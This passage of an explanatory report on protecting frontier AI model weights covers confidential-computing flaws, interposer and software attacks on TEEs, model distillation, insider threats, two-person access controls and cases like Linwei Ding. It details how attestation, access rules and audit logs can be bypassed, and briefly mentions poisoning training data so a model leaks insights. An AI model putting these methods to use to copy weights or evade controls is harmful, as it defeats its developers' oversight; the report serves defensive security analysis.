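NVIDIA's protection also depends on the main processor, which usually comes from Intel or AMD. The software that controls the accelerator runs in a protected virtual machine on that processor, and the developer needs proof that both devices are in the right state. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection can therefore undermine NVIDIA's.

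Large clusters are harder to protect. The largest group of accelerators that NVIDIA can protect is one rack of its Vera Rubin system, which links 72 of them. Jain and colleagues point out that the networks between racks don't get this encryption, and that one unprotected machine breaks the guarantee for the whole cluster. A single rack has ample memory for a one-terabyte model, so this limit matters more for training than for answering customers' queries.

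Developers can't fully check NVIDIA's claims because most of the system is proprietary. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found only one open-source component and had to rely on scattered documents, experiments and informed speculation for the rest.

### What it costs in speed

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the confidential mode hardly slowed calculations inside the accelerator. The bottleneck was moving data between the main processor and the accelerator. Jain and colleagues, citing measurements from 2024 and 2025, put the added delay at about 10 to 20 percent, so a 10-second answer would take 11 or 12 seconds.

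Several of Zhu's co-authors worked for Phala Network, which builds products on this hardware, and Jain and colleagues were proposing an alternative to it, so neither group is quite neutral. But the two findings are compatible. A server loads the weights once and afterwards moves mostly small amounts of text, so slow transfers should matter less for a model that runs for weeks than for one that engineers keep reloading. Even a 20 percent delay seems worth accepting to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, although a company short of chips may disagree.

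### Protecting users and protecting weights

The services already on sale mostly use confidential computing to protect customers' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. Both companies run these services on machines they control and promise users that their own staff can't read the requests. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service that shields prompts and answers from the infrastructure's operator.

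Such a service does not necessarily protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting user data and protecting weights as independent aims, because a system can decrypt a user's message only inside a TEE while engineers keep unencrypted copies of the model elsewhere. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that developers can do both by also encrypting the weights so that only the protected servers can read them. It puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027 at about 70 percent.

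Weights are harder to protect than users' conversations. An intruder who defeats the protection of one server can read the conversations that pass through it, which may be a tiny share of the total. If that server holds the whole model, the intruder can also copy all the weights and needs no further access. A failure rate that is tolerable for private messages could therefore be much too high for weights.

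Anthropic was still in the early stages of building such a system when it published the design in 2025, and said it was too soon to predict what the system would offer. Because some of its accelerators didn't fully support confidential computing, the design has the loader control the accelerator from an isolated virtual machine on the host. Techniques for sharing the host's encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic planned to keep relying on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. The design would protect the weights from much of Anthropic's own software, but a developer using it would still have to trust its compute provider.

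### Attacks with a circuit board

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that bypass TEEs when the attacker has physical access to the server. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the server's memory and the motherboard and lets the attacker watch or redirect the traffic between memory and processor.

| Attack | Cost of the equipment | Memory affected | What failed |
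|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Isolation of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | At most $1,000 | DDR4 | Secrecy of data and attestation keys on Intel servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Secrecy of keys on current Intel and AMD servers, and the link between NVIDIA's attestation and a particular machine |

The Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. The WireTap figure is the top of the range that Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives for the two DDR4 attacks together. The low prices were surprising because earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The TEE.fail attacker also needs control of the operating system, but the provider's administrators already have it, so this requirement gives a tenant little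 protection from them.

The attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing the key, and gradually work out what some of them mean. Intel's older protection for personal computers avoided this, but it could cover only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel adopted the weaker method to extend protection to a terabyte. AI models need the larger capacity, so the older design would not work for them.

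Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to prove its identity, and used it to sign false attestations. For anyone who relies on attestation, this is arguably worse than if they had stolen a language model. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and so pass the checks while running AI software with no protection. A key service that accepted such an attestation would send the thief the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would not have to enter the developer's data centre, since a key extracted from a second-hand server could work just as well.

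A developer can close off this last possibility by listing the individual processors that may receive the key. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists and checks on each machine's location. An attacker then has to tamper with a listed server in a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own machines, also treats tightly guarded data centres as more resistant to tampering. But the guards and technicians there usually work for the provider, so the developer is again relying on the provider. The KU Leuven researchers name maintenance staff as possible attackers and warn that the attack would leave no trace.

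Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with an interposer, as it had stated in 2021. It also said that an optional integrity check on newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks were out of scope. Software updates can't change the encryption circuits in existing processors, so a full fix requires new chips.

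Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that this technology is supposed to guard against physical access. The companies are right that their technical documents excluded physical attacks. Still, customers buy confidential computing because someone else holds the machines and can open them. RAND's conditions for using TEEs at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, which these servers don't provide.

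### Attacks through software alone

Some developers worry mainly about the provider's software, not physical attacks. Two results from 2026 weaken the hardware's protection against that software too. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud host interferes with how an AMD processor sets up its memory routing at startup. The host can then read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time and required no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, also using only software.

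AMD also states publicly that its protections do not cover some software attacks. *SNPeek*, AMD's response to a research toolkit of the same name, treats the side channels that a malicious hypervisor can observe as known and out of scope. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as the timing of a program's memory use. Like radio emissions, these clues threaten encryption keys more than whole models.

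The hardware is still useful despite these findings. Without it, a provider's administrator can read a server's memory with standard tools, whereas reading protected memory requires a working exploit for that processor. The developer can also refuse to release the key to processors with known flaws. These protections are probably enough to stop a dishonest employee acting alone, but they would be less of an obstacle to a state that collects undisclosed flaws.

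### CloakLM, a software alternative

Jain and colleagues say that most inference still runs without confidential computing, so they looked for a defence that needs no special hardware. They started from the fact that the software that runs language models normally places the weights in long, unbroken stretches of the accelerator's memory. A thief who copies the raw memory can use this regularity to work out where each layer begins and ends.

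CloakLM, published in June 2026, removes the regularity by loading the layers in random order and scattering them across memory in two-megabyte pages, which it can reshuffle later. It also fills the connection between the main processor and the accelerator with dummy traffic to slow anyone copying data through it. The serving software keeps a map of the pages, so the model runs as before.

To test this, the researchers copied an accelerator's memory with a known attack and tried to rebuild the model by rearranging the memory pages until the result gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time, because 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

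That number applies only if a thief has to test complete orders. If a thief could tell from the weights which pages belong next to each other, there would be only 992 ordered pairs to compare. Jain and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack. In a different scheme, ArrowCloak, a TEE transforms the weights mathematically before giving them to an untrusted accelerator. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) shows how to break that scheme by exploiting patterns that remain in the transformed weights.

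In tests on models of up to 30 billion weights, CloakLM caused no measurable slowdown in normal operation. Each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator, which made little difference when reshuffles were at least a thousand model steps apart. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or 18 minutes for a one-terabyte model loaded over a single connection. It gave less protection than the shuffling, increasing the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, which is still too little time for most security teams to respond.

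There is also less evidence that shuffling protects against someone who taps the connection while the weights are loading. The researchers simulated the tap in software and tested it on a small network of a type used for image recognition, not a language model. Shuffling cut the reconstructed network's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing between its two possible answers.

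CloakLM's main limit is that it assumes an honest operating system and hypervisor. Whoever controls those can read the map and put the pages back in order. It may hinder another tenant on the same machine or someone with a hardware probe, but it does nothing about hostile software run by the machine's operator, which is the problem confidential computing was designed to solve. Jain and colleagues present the two as complementary and describe their aim as making theft harder, not as secrecy.

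### Which thieves would fail

The table applies these results to people who might try to steal weights from a rented server. It assumes that the developer controls the key service and uses current hardware.

| Would-be thief | Confidential computing | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant who gains access to the accelerator's memory | Should fail | Gets scrambled pages |
| Provider's administrator with standard tools | Should fail | Succeeds |
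| Provider's administrator with an unpatched processor flaw | May succeed | Succeeds |
| Technician who can open the server and fit an interposer | May succeed | Slowed, if the technician has no access to the software |
| Developer's engineer who can approve a new loader | May succeed | Succeeds |
| Customer who trains a copy on the model's answers | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Confidential computing means a developer no longer has to trust every administrator at the provider, but it shifts trust to anyone who can change the loader, the build system or the rules for releasing the key, which makes those people more valuable targets. A bug in the loader could let an attacker in without their help, because someone outside the TEE can send the loader malformed data and may be able to take it over.

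A TEE also protects only the copies of the weights inside it. Developers normally train and fine-tune models outside a TEE, so unencrypted weights exist before anyone encrypts them for delivery. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready or training inside a TEE from the start. But a developer that is still improving a model needs its working copy, and training a frontier model inside a TEE would require protection that spans many racks.

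## The case that protecting weights buys little

Sceptics accept that air gaps, egress limits and confidential computing can make weights harder to steal, but doubt that this matters much, because a rival can get most of the benefit without stealing them. It can train its own model on answers from the developer's model, learn the developer's methods from people who know them, or wait a few months until another company gives away a nearly equivalent model.

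### Copying a model through its answers

Developers routinely distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's answers. OpenAI has complained since early 2025 that competitors distil its models without permission, and in 2026 Anthropic published detailed allegations.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

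| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the text |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers |
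| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean and grade training material |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its customers' sessions through Claude |

Most of these companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, because another model can learn more from the steps than from the final answer. Anthropic tries to withhold the full text and returns a coded reference that Claude can use later to resume its reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full text.

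Protecting the weights would not have prevented any of this. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, Alibaba's exchanges came to about 600 gigabytes of text, comparable to the size of a large model. All of it left the servers as ordinary answers, which an egress limit has to permit.

Anthropic can ban accounts that behave suspiciously, but a company can also buy other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the models' responses. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes the use of purchased logs as especially hard to stop, because the people in the conversations were legitimate users.

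Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it has a stake in the dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports US limits on selling them chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that China rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a reply from the companies. But three US agencies have made similar accusations, and Anthropic describes its methods in some detail.

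The counts are also weak evidence of how much ability the copiers gained. They include requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to serve their own customers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected.

### What a distilled copy lacks

A distiller can copy only what a model does in response to requests, so it can't copy a model it has no access to. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. A thief inside the company's network could still take either model's weights.

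Safeguards can also hinder distillation. Zhipu allegedly tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another US developer's model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. A thief who had Fable's weights would not have had this problem.

Dangerous abilities can still spread through distillation. Anthropic says that in its own research, a distilled model could help with biological or cyber threats even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic gave no measurements, so it is unclear how much weaker such a copy would be than the original. If it were only slightly weaker, guarding the weights of a model the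 public can query would achieve little against a company that can afford millions of requests.

The sceptics' case is weaker when it treats a stolen model as equivalent to a customer's account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover people using Claude for work that might support biological weapons partly because it runs the system itself. It could then ban the accounts and improve its safeguards. Nobody can do this with a copy on a thief's own machines, and the thief can also train the copy further for a particular purpose. But a distilled model is equally free of supervision, so the main advantage of stealing a model over distilling one is that the stolen model is better.

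### Ideas that fit into a conversation

A developer's lead also depends on knowing how to train a good model. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a model's architecture, ways of selecting training data, and methods for improving a model after its main training. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that acquired a year's worth of them could therefore train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

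Some of the most valuable insights are short. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A page of text is about three kilobytes, so a connection capped at one megabyte per second could send it in about three milliseconds. Someone who remembers the idea can also pass it on without using the connection. Engineers need to know a method to use it, so descriptions of it accumulate in code, documents, messages and slides.

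The report lists 44 attack vectors. It takes 38 from RAND's 2024 list for weights and adds six, most of which involve watching or talking to people:

- drawing an insight out of someone in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- reading it over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

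The 20 experts RAND consulted were most concerned about human sources, including staff who let something slip at a conference. They rated several methods, including the use of exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs. An internal coding assistant can also cause a leak if it has read the whole codebase and answers questions from an engineer who isn't allowed to see all of it.

RAND matches its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to the same five classes of attacker it used for weights.

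| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with their own access lists, no personal devices for AI research |
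| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | Separate encryption for each compartment, strict rules on foreign travel, false documents that reveal who leaked them |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one working in two of the top compartments, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site |

Compartments are RAND's main answer to the claim that ideas can't be protected. A researcher who knows one part of a training method can give away only that part. RAND thinks many developers already meet most of ISL1 and ISL2. It thinks the top two levels might require government help and would restrict daily research much more than guarding a weights file does. The protection can only be partial, because outsiders can infer some insights from how a model behaves, and a method that hundreds of engineers use can't stay in a small compartment.

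Sceptics also have to show that a thief who has the ideas doesn't need the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs compute, data and engineers to apply an insight. Stealing the weights therefore lets a company with little compute skip the training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If insights cut the compute needed to a third each year, a company would need about two years' worth of them to make up for a tenfold disadvantage (3 × 3 = 9), and its rival would have advanced further by then.

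Insights last longer than weights, since a better training method can improve every later model. A state with its own AI industry might therefore prefer insights, while a criminal group without a large computing cluster could use only the weights. Access to weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so a developer that stopped guarding its weights because insights leak anyway would leak more insights. For this reason, RAND builds its security levels for insights on top of its levels for weights.

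### Free models a few months behind

Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. If one of these open-weight models will soon match a closed model, whose weights are secret, then someone who steals the closed model only gains that capability a little earlier. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

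For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

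This test is generous, because an open model can pass it even if it is probably still worse than the closed one. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. A thief could steal an unreleased model, so the lag between public releases understates what the thief would gain.

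The lag between open and closed models matters most for abilities that could do serious harm, such as hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measured that lag. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

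AISI warned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

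A few months can be valuable to defenders. While only closed models have a new hacking skill, companies with access to them can find and repair flaws before criminals get the same skill without safeguards. A theft soon after a large advance would end this period early. Sceptics can reply that open models are already dangerous. In a test listed by Epoch, GLM-5.3 created working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. That is a good reason to patch faster, but a more capable stolen model could still add to the danger.

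The open-weight argument also depends partly on the distillation argument. Moonshot and Zhipu, which make some of the best open models, are among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. If distillation explains much of their progress, making copying harder would also lengthen open models' lag and make theft more valuable. As a rough guide to how far the alleged copies trail, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index, against 155 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Alibaba allegedly distilled. The margins of error overlap, and Alibaba released that Qwen model before the 151 million exchanges took place, so the comparison can't show what effect they had.

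### Worthless, or worth less than it costs

Weight security would be worthless only if thieves could immediately get equally good models elsewhere, and the tests by Epoch, AISI and CAISI all show that they cannot. It is more plausible that some weight security costs more than the resulting delay is worth. Whether it does depends on how long the thief's advantage would last.

Suppose a thief starts as soon as a model is finished. The head start over everyone else is

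H = L − T − U

where L is the time until an equally capable model is freely available, T is the time the theft takes, and U is the time needed to get the stolen model running. The table assumes that U is one month. It uses two theft times from the earlier one-terabyte example: 17 hours with an egress limit alone, and 145 days if the developer also checks its answers for hidden data.

| Time the theft takes | Head start if L is 4 months | If L is 7 months | If L is 12 months |
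|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 145 days | None | About 1 month | About 6 months |

A short lag therefore reduces the value of a theft, but it also makes protection easier, because the defences don't have to hold for long. With a lag of four months, slowing the thief down would be enough. This supports sceptics who oppose spending tens of billions of dollars on isolated data centres for models that others will soon match, but it doesn't justify neglecting cheaper measures such as multifactor authentication, which also protect customers' data and the machines. Much more expensive protection could be worthwhile for an unreleased model whose hacking or biological abilities no open model will match for a year, even if it slowed research.

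Neither L nor U is known accurately for the models that matter most. AISI's results cover only hacking, and they compare open models with closed ones that were already on sale. Estimating U requires finding out how long a thief would need to work out the architecture, obtain enough chips, write software to run the model and repair any damage from compression. A company that already runs its own large models might need only days, while a criminal group could take months. A developer could measure this by giving an outside team the files without documentation, in a secure building, and timing how long the team takes to get useful answers.

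## Whether access controls hold against employees and administrators

A thief gains the longest head start by stealing a model before its developer releases it. At that stage, hardly anyone outside the developer and its compute provider has access to the model, so the developer has to worry about insiders. Because insiders already have access, the developer has to control what each of them, including the administrators who run the controls, can do with the model.

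### One request to read the weights

Security teams use the term privileged access management for the rules and software that control powerful accounts. Suppose a researcher needs to look at part of a model's weights to find out why the model has started giving garbled answers. In a well-run system, her request might go like this:

1. Her everyday account can send questions to the model but can't open the weight files. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the rights its current work requires. She asks to read one checkpoint for four hours and gives her reason.
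2. She proves her identity with a physical security key. The server sends a random number, and a chip in the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the chip. The system also checks that she is using a company laptop.
3. A second person who knows the project reads the request and approves it with their own key. The software rejects any approval that comes from the applicant.
4. The system issues a temporary credential that works only for that checkpoint and that laptop.
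5. She connects through a gateway that records her session and sends the recording to a separate system, where she can't edit it.
6. After four hours the credential expires and the gateway cuts the connection. Nobody has to remember to remove her access.

The time limit mainly helps against outsiders who steal a credential. If 50 researchers have permanent access, an intruder can use any of their accounts at any hour, which comes to 438,000 account-hours a year. Limiting each researcher to four hours a week cuts that total by about 98 percent, to 10,400.

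Limiting access to recorded four-hour sessions that a second person must approve gives limited protection against a dishonest researcher, who can wait for an approved session and then copy the model. Copying a one-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre connection takes about 13 minutes, and the recording would help investigators only after the copy was gone. The main obstacle is the second person, who has to read the request and be willing to refuse it. Someone who gets 40 requests a day will probably stop reading them. A developer can test its approvers by occasionally sending a request that they ought to reject.

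Anthropic said in May 2025 that its ASL-3 protections included two-person authorisation for access to model weights. No frontier developer appears to have published how often its approvers reject requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the second person is a real check.

### How many people a thief could recruit

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people with access matters so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a thief has a 0.1 percent chance each year of recruiting any given person with access, and that each person's decision is independent of the others'. With *n* people and a chance *p* for each, the probability of at least one recruit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the theft needs two people, the case of exactly one recruit no longer counts, and the probability is

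1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | Chance of at least one recruit in a year | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 26 percent |
| 50 | About 5 percent | About 0.1 percent |

Nobody knows the recruitment rate, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages. Cutting the group from 1,000 to 50 reduces the risk about 13-fold, and requiring two colluders reduces it about another 40-fold. Two-person approval is much less effective in a large group, because a thief who can approach 1,000 people has a fair chance of finding two who will collude.

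Real insiders are not independent of one another. A foreign government that has recruited one employee can ask that person who else might help, and a round of layoffs can give many people the same grievance at once. The *Straits Times* article "US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case" reports that two Twitter employees were accused of helping Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. A court found one of them guilty in 2022, and the other left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. If a thief who has one insider has a 10 percent chance of getting a second, the risk for the group of 50 is about 0.5 percent, four times the estimate that assumes independence.

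The second person may also be careless rather than corrupt. If approvers grant nine requests in ten without checking them, an insider can usually succeed alone, and the risk rises back above 4 percent. NIST's catalogue of controls suggests rotating the duty of approval to make collusion harder, and choosing the approver at random has a similar effect. An insider with one accomplice among 49 colleagues would have only a 2 percent chance of drawing the accomplice on any one request. Repeated requests would improve the odds but might attract attention.

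### Administrators who can change the rules

Software enforces the two-person rule, and an administrator who maintains that software may be able to bypass the rule. They might add an accomplice to the list of approvers, register a second security key in a colleague's name and approve their own request, or restore a backup of the weights to a machine that the rule doesn't cover. If the administrator can also delete logs, the bypass may go undetected.

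A developer can protect changes to the access rules at least as strictly as the weights. Under SP 800-53, an organisation can require two people to approve any privileged command (AC-3(2)) and the deletion of audit records (AU-9(5)). It can also have separate teams grant access and run the storage, so that no team can both grant access and open the storage. These restrictions also have to apply to programs, including AI agents that hold credentials, because an administrator who can't read a file may control a program that can.

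Cryptography offers a stronger form of the two-person rule, one that an administrator can't turn off by changing a setting. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described how to split a key among several people. To require two of them, software picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any possible secret. Requiring three people works the same way with a parabola. A developer could split the key for a "break glass" account this way, so that one person in the legal department could no longer open everything alone.

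A split key becomes unusable if too many holders are unreachable or have left the company. Spare shares reduce that risk, but each one gives a thief another person to recruit. The complete key still exists somewhere while people are using it, so it should be inside tamper-resistant hardware rather than on an administrator's laptop.

The US National Security Agency faced this problem after Edward Snowden, who had worked as a systems administrator, took its files. In 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency would introduce a two-person rule and cut its administrators, then about 1,000, by about 90 percent. On the illustrative assumptions above, cutting the number to 100 would reduce the yearly chance that at least one administrator is recruited from 63 percent to about 10 percent. An AI developer can automate much of its administration too, but it still needs some administrators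 to repair the system when the automation fails.

### Using weights without being able to copy them

A copy-resistant interface, which RAND's framework requires from SL3 upwards, lets researchers use the weights without opening the files. Software on the protected servers accepts a fixed set of operations, such as running the model on a text, fine-tuning it on a dataset or measuring how strongly one part of it responds to a word. The software does the calculation on those servers and returns only the result. If a researcher fine-tunes the model, the new weights stay on the server and the researcher gets a name to use for them in later requests.

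The results of running a model can reveal its weights, even to an employee who cannot read them directly. A layer of a language model mostly multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights. If the list has 8,192 numbers, someone who sees the outputs for 8,192 suitably different inputs can solve for the whole table with school algebra. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used a related method on the public interfaces of two older OpenAI models and recovered the final layer of each for under $20. A research interface that returns internal values gives an insider much more information than those public interfaces did.

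An insider who uses algebra to work out the weights from a model's outputs still has to take out at least as many bytes as the weights occupy. The table in the example has about 67 million weights, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and the outputs needed to solve for it take up the same space. An interface can therefore limit the volume of results instead of trying to recognise suspicious questions. With a limit of one megabyte per researcher per day, about 300 pages of text, one researcher would need over 2,700 years to copy out a one-terabyte model. Fifty researchers working together, with 16-fold compression, would need more than three years.

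One megabyte a day is enough for scores, charts and short samples, but far too little for researchers who study a model's internal workings and want to store millions of internal values. They could keep those values on the protected servers and analyse them there, though more slowly. The interface doesn't remove the insider problem, because the engineers who maintain it can still reach the files, but it reduces the number of people with that access from everyone who uses the weights to those few engineers.

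### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

The best-documented insider theft from an AI company took place at Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres, so he had authorised access to confidential information about them. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account.

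The uploads began in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors first counted over 500 files, then more than 1,000 in a second indictment in 2025. The trade secrets described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* covered Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

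At least two controls failed. Google's data loss prevention software, which is supposed to catch confidential material leaving the network, missed the converted files. Least privilege also seems to have been weak. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports the defence's claim that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 percent, a group that size would include about 160 recruits a year. Prosecutors said that Ding had an intern scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China. The badge reader checked only the card, and the intern may not have known why Ding wanted it scanned. A two-person rule can fail in the same way if the second person trusts a colleague's story.

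Sources differ on what led Google to act against Ding. Bloomberg Government reports that Google locked him out in late 2023 after learning that he had presented his own start-up to investors in China. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a lawyer's review of the case, says prosecutors indicated that Google detected anomalous activity. Both may be true, but in either case Google acted months after the last upload. Locking him out could stop further copying but couldn't retrieve the files, which he downloaded to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

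In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* explains that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

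Ding's lawyers also cited the wide access in his defence. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and they argued that Google had not. The jury disagreed, but a developer that lets all its employees read everything risks losing this legal protection.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations there, and the law presumes him innocent. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that on 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the department, OpenAI worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier,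 and cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it.

If the allegations are true, physical access control failed first, because an unauthorised employee entered the room and left a device there. It may have failed again after the device was discovered. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that cameras recorded the employee, Alfozan, back in the room on 5 October, looking behind the television. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. But OpenAI said that it was coordinating with the FBI and reducing his access in stages to avoid disrupting the investigation, so it may have accepted some of this risk deliberately. Alfozan also allegedly used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives' meetings. A tool that answers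 such questions for any employee makes it easier for an insider to find targets.

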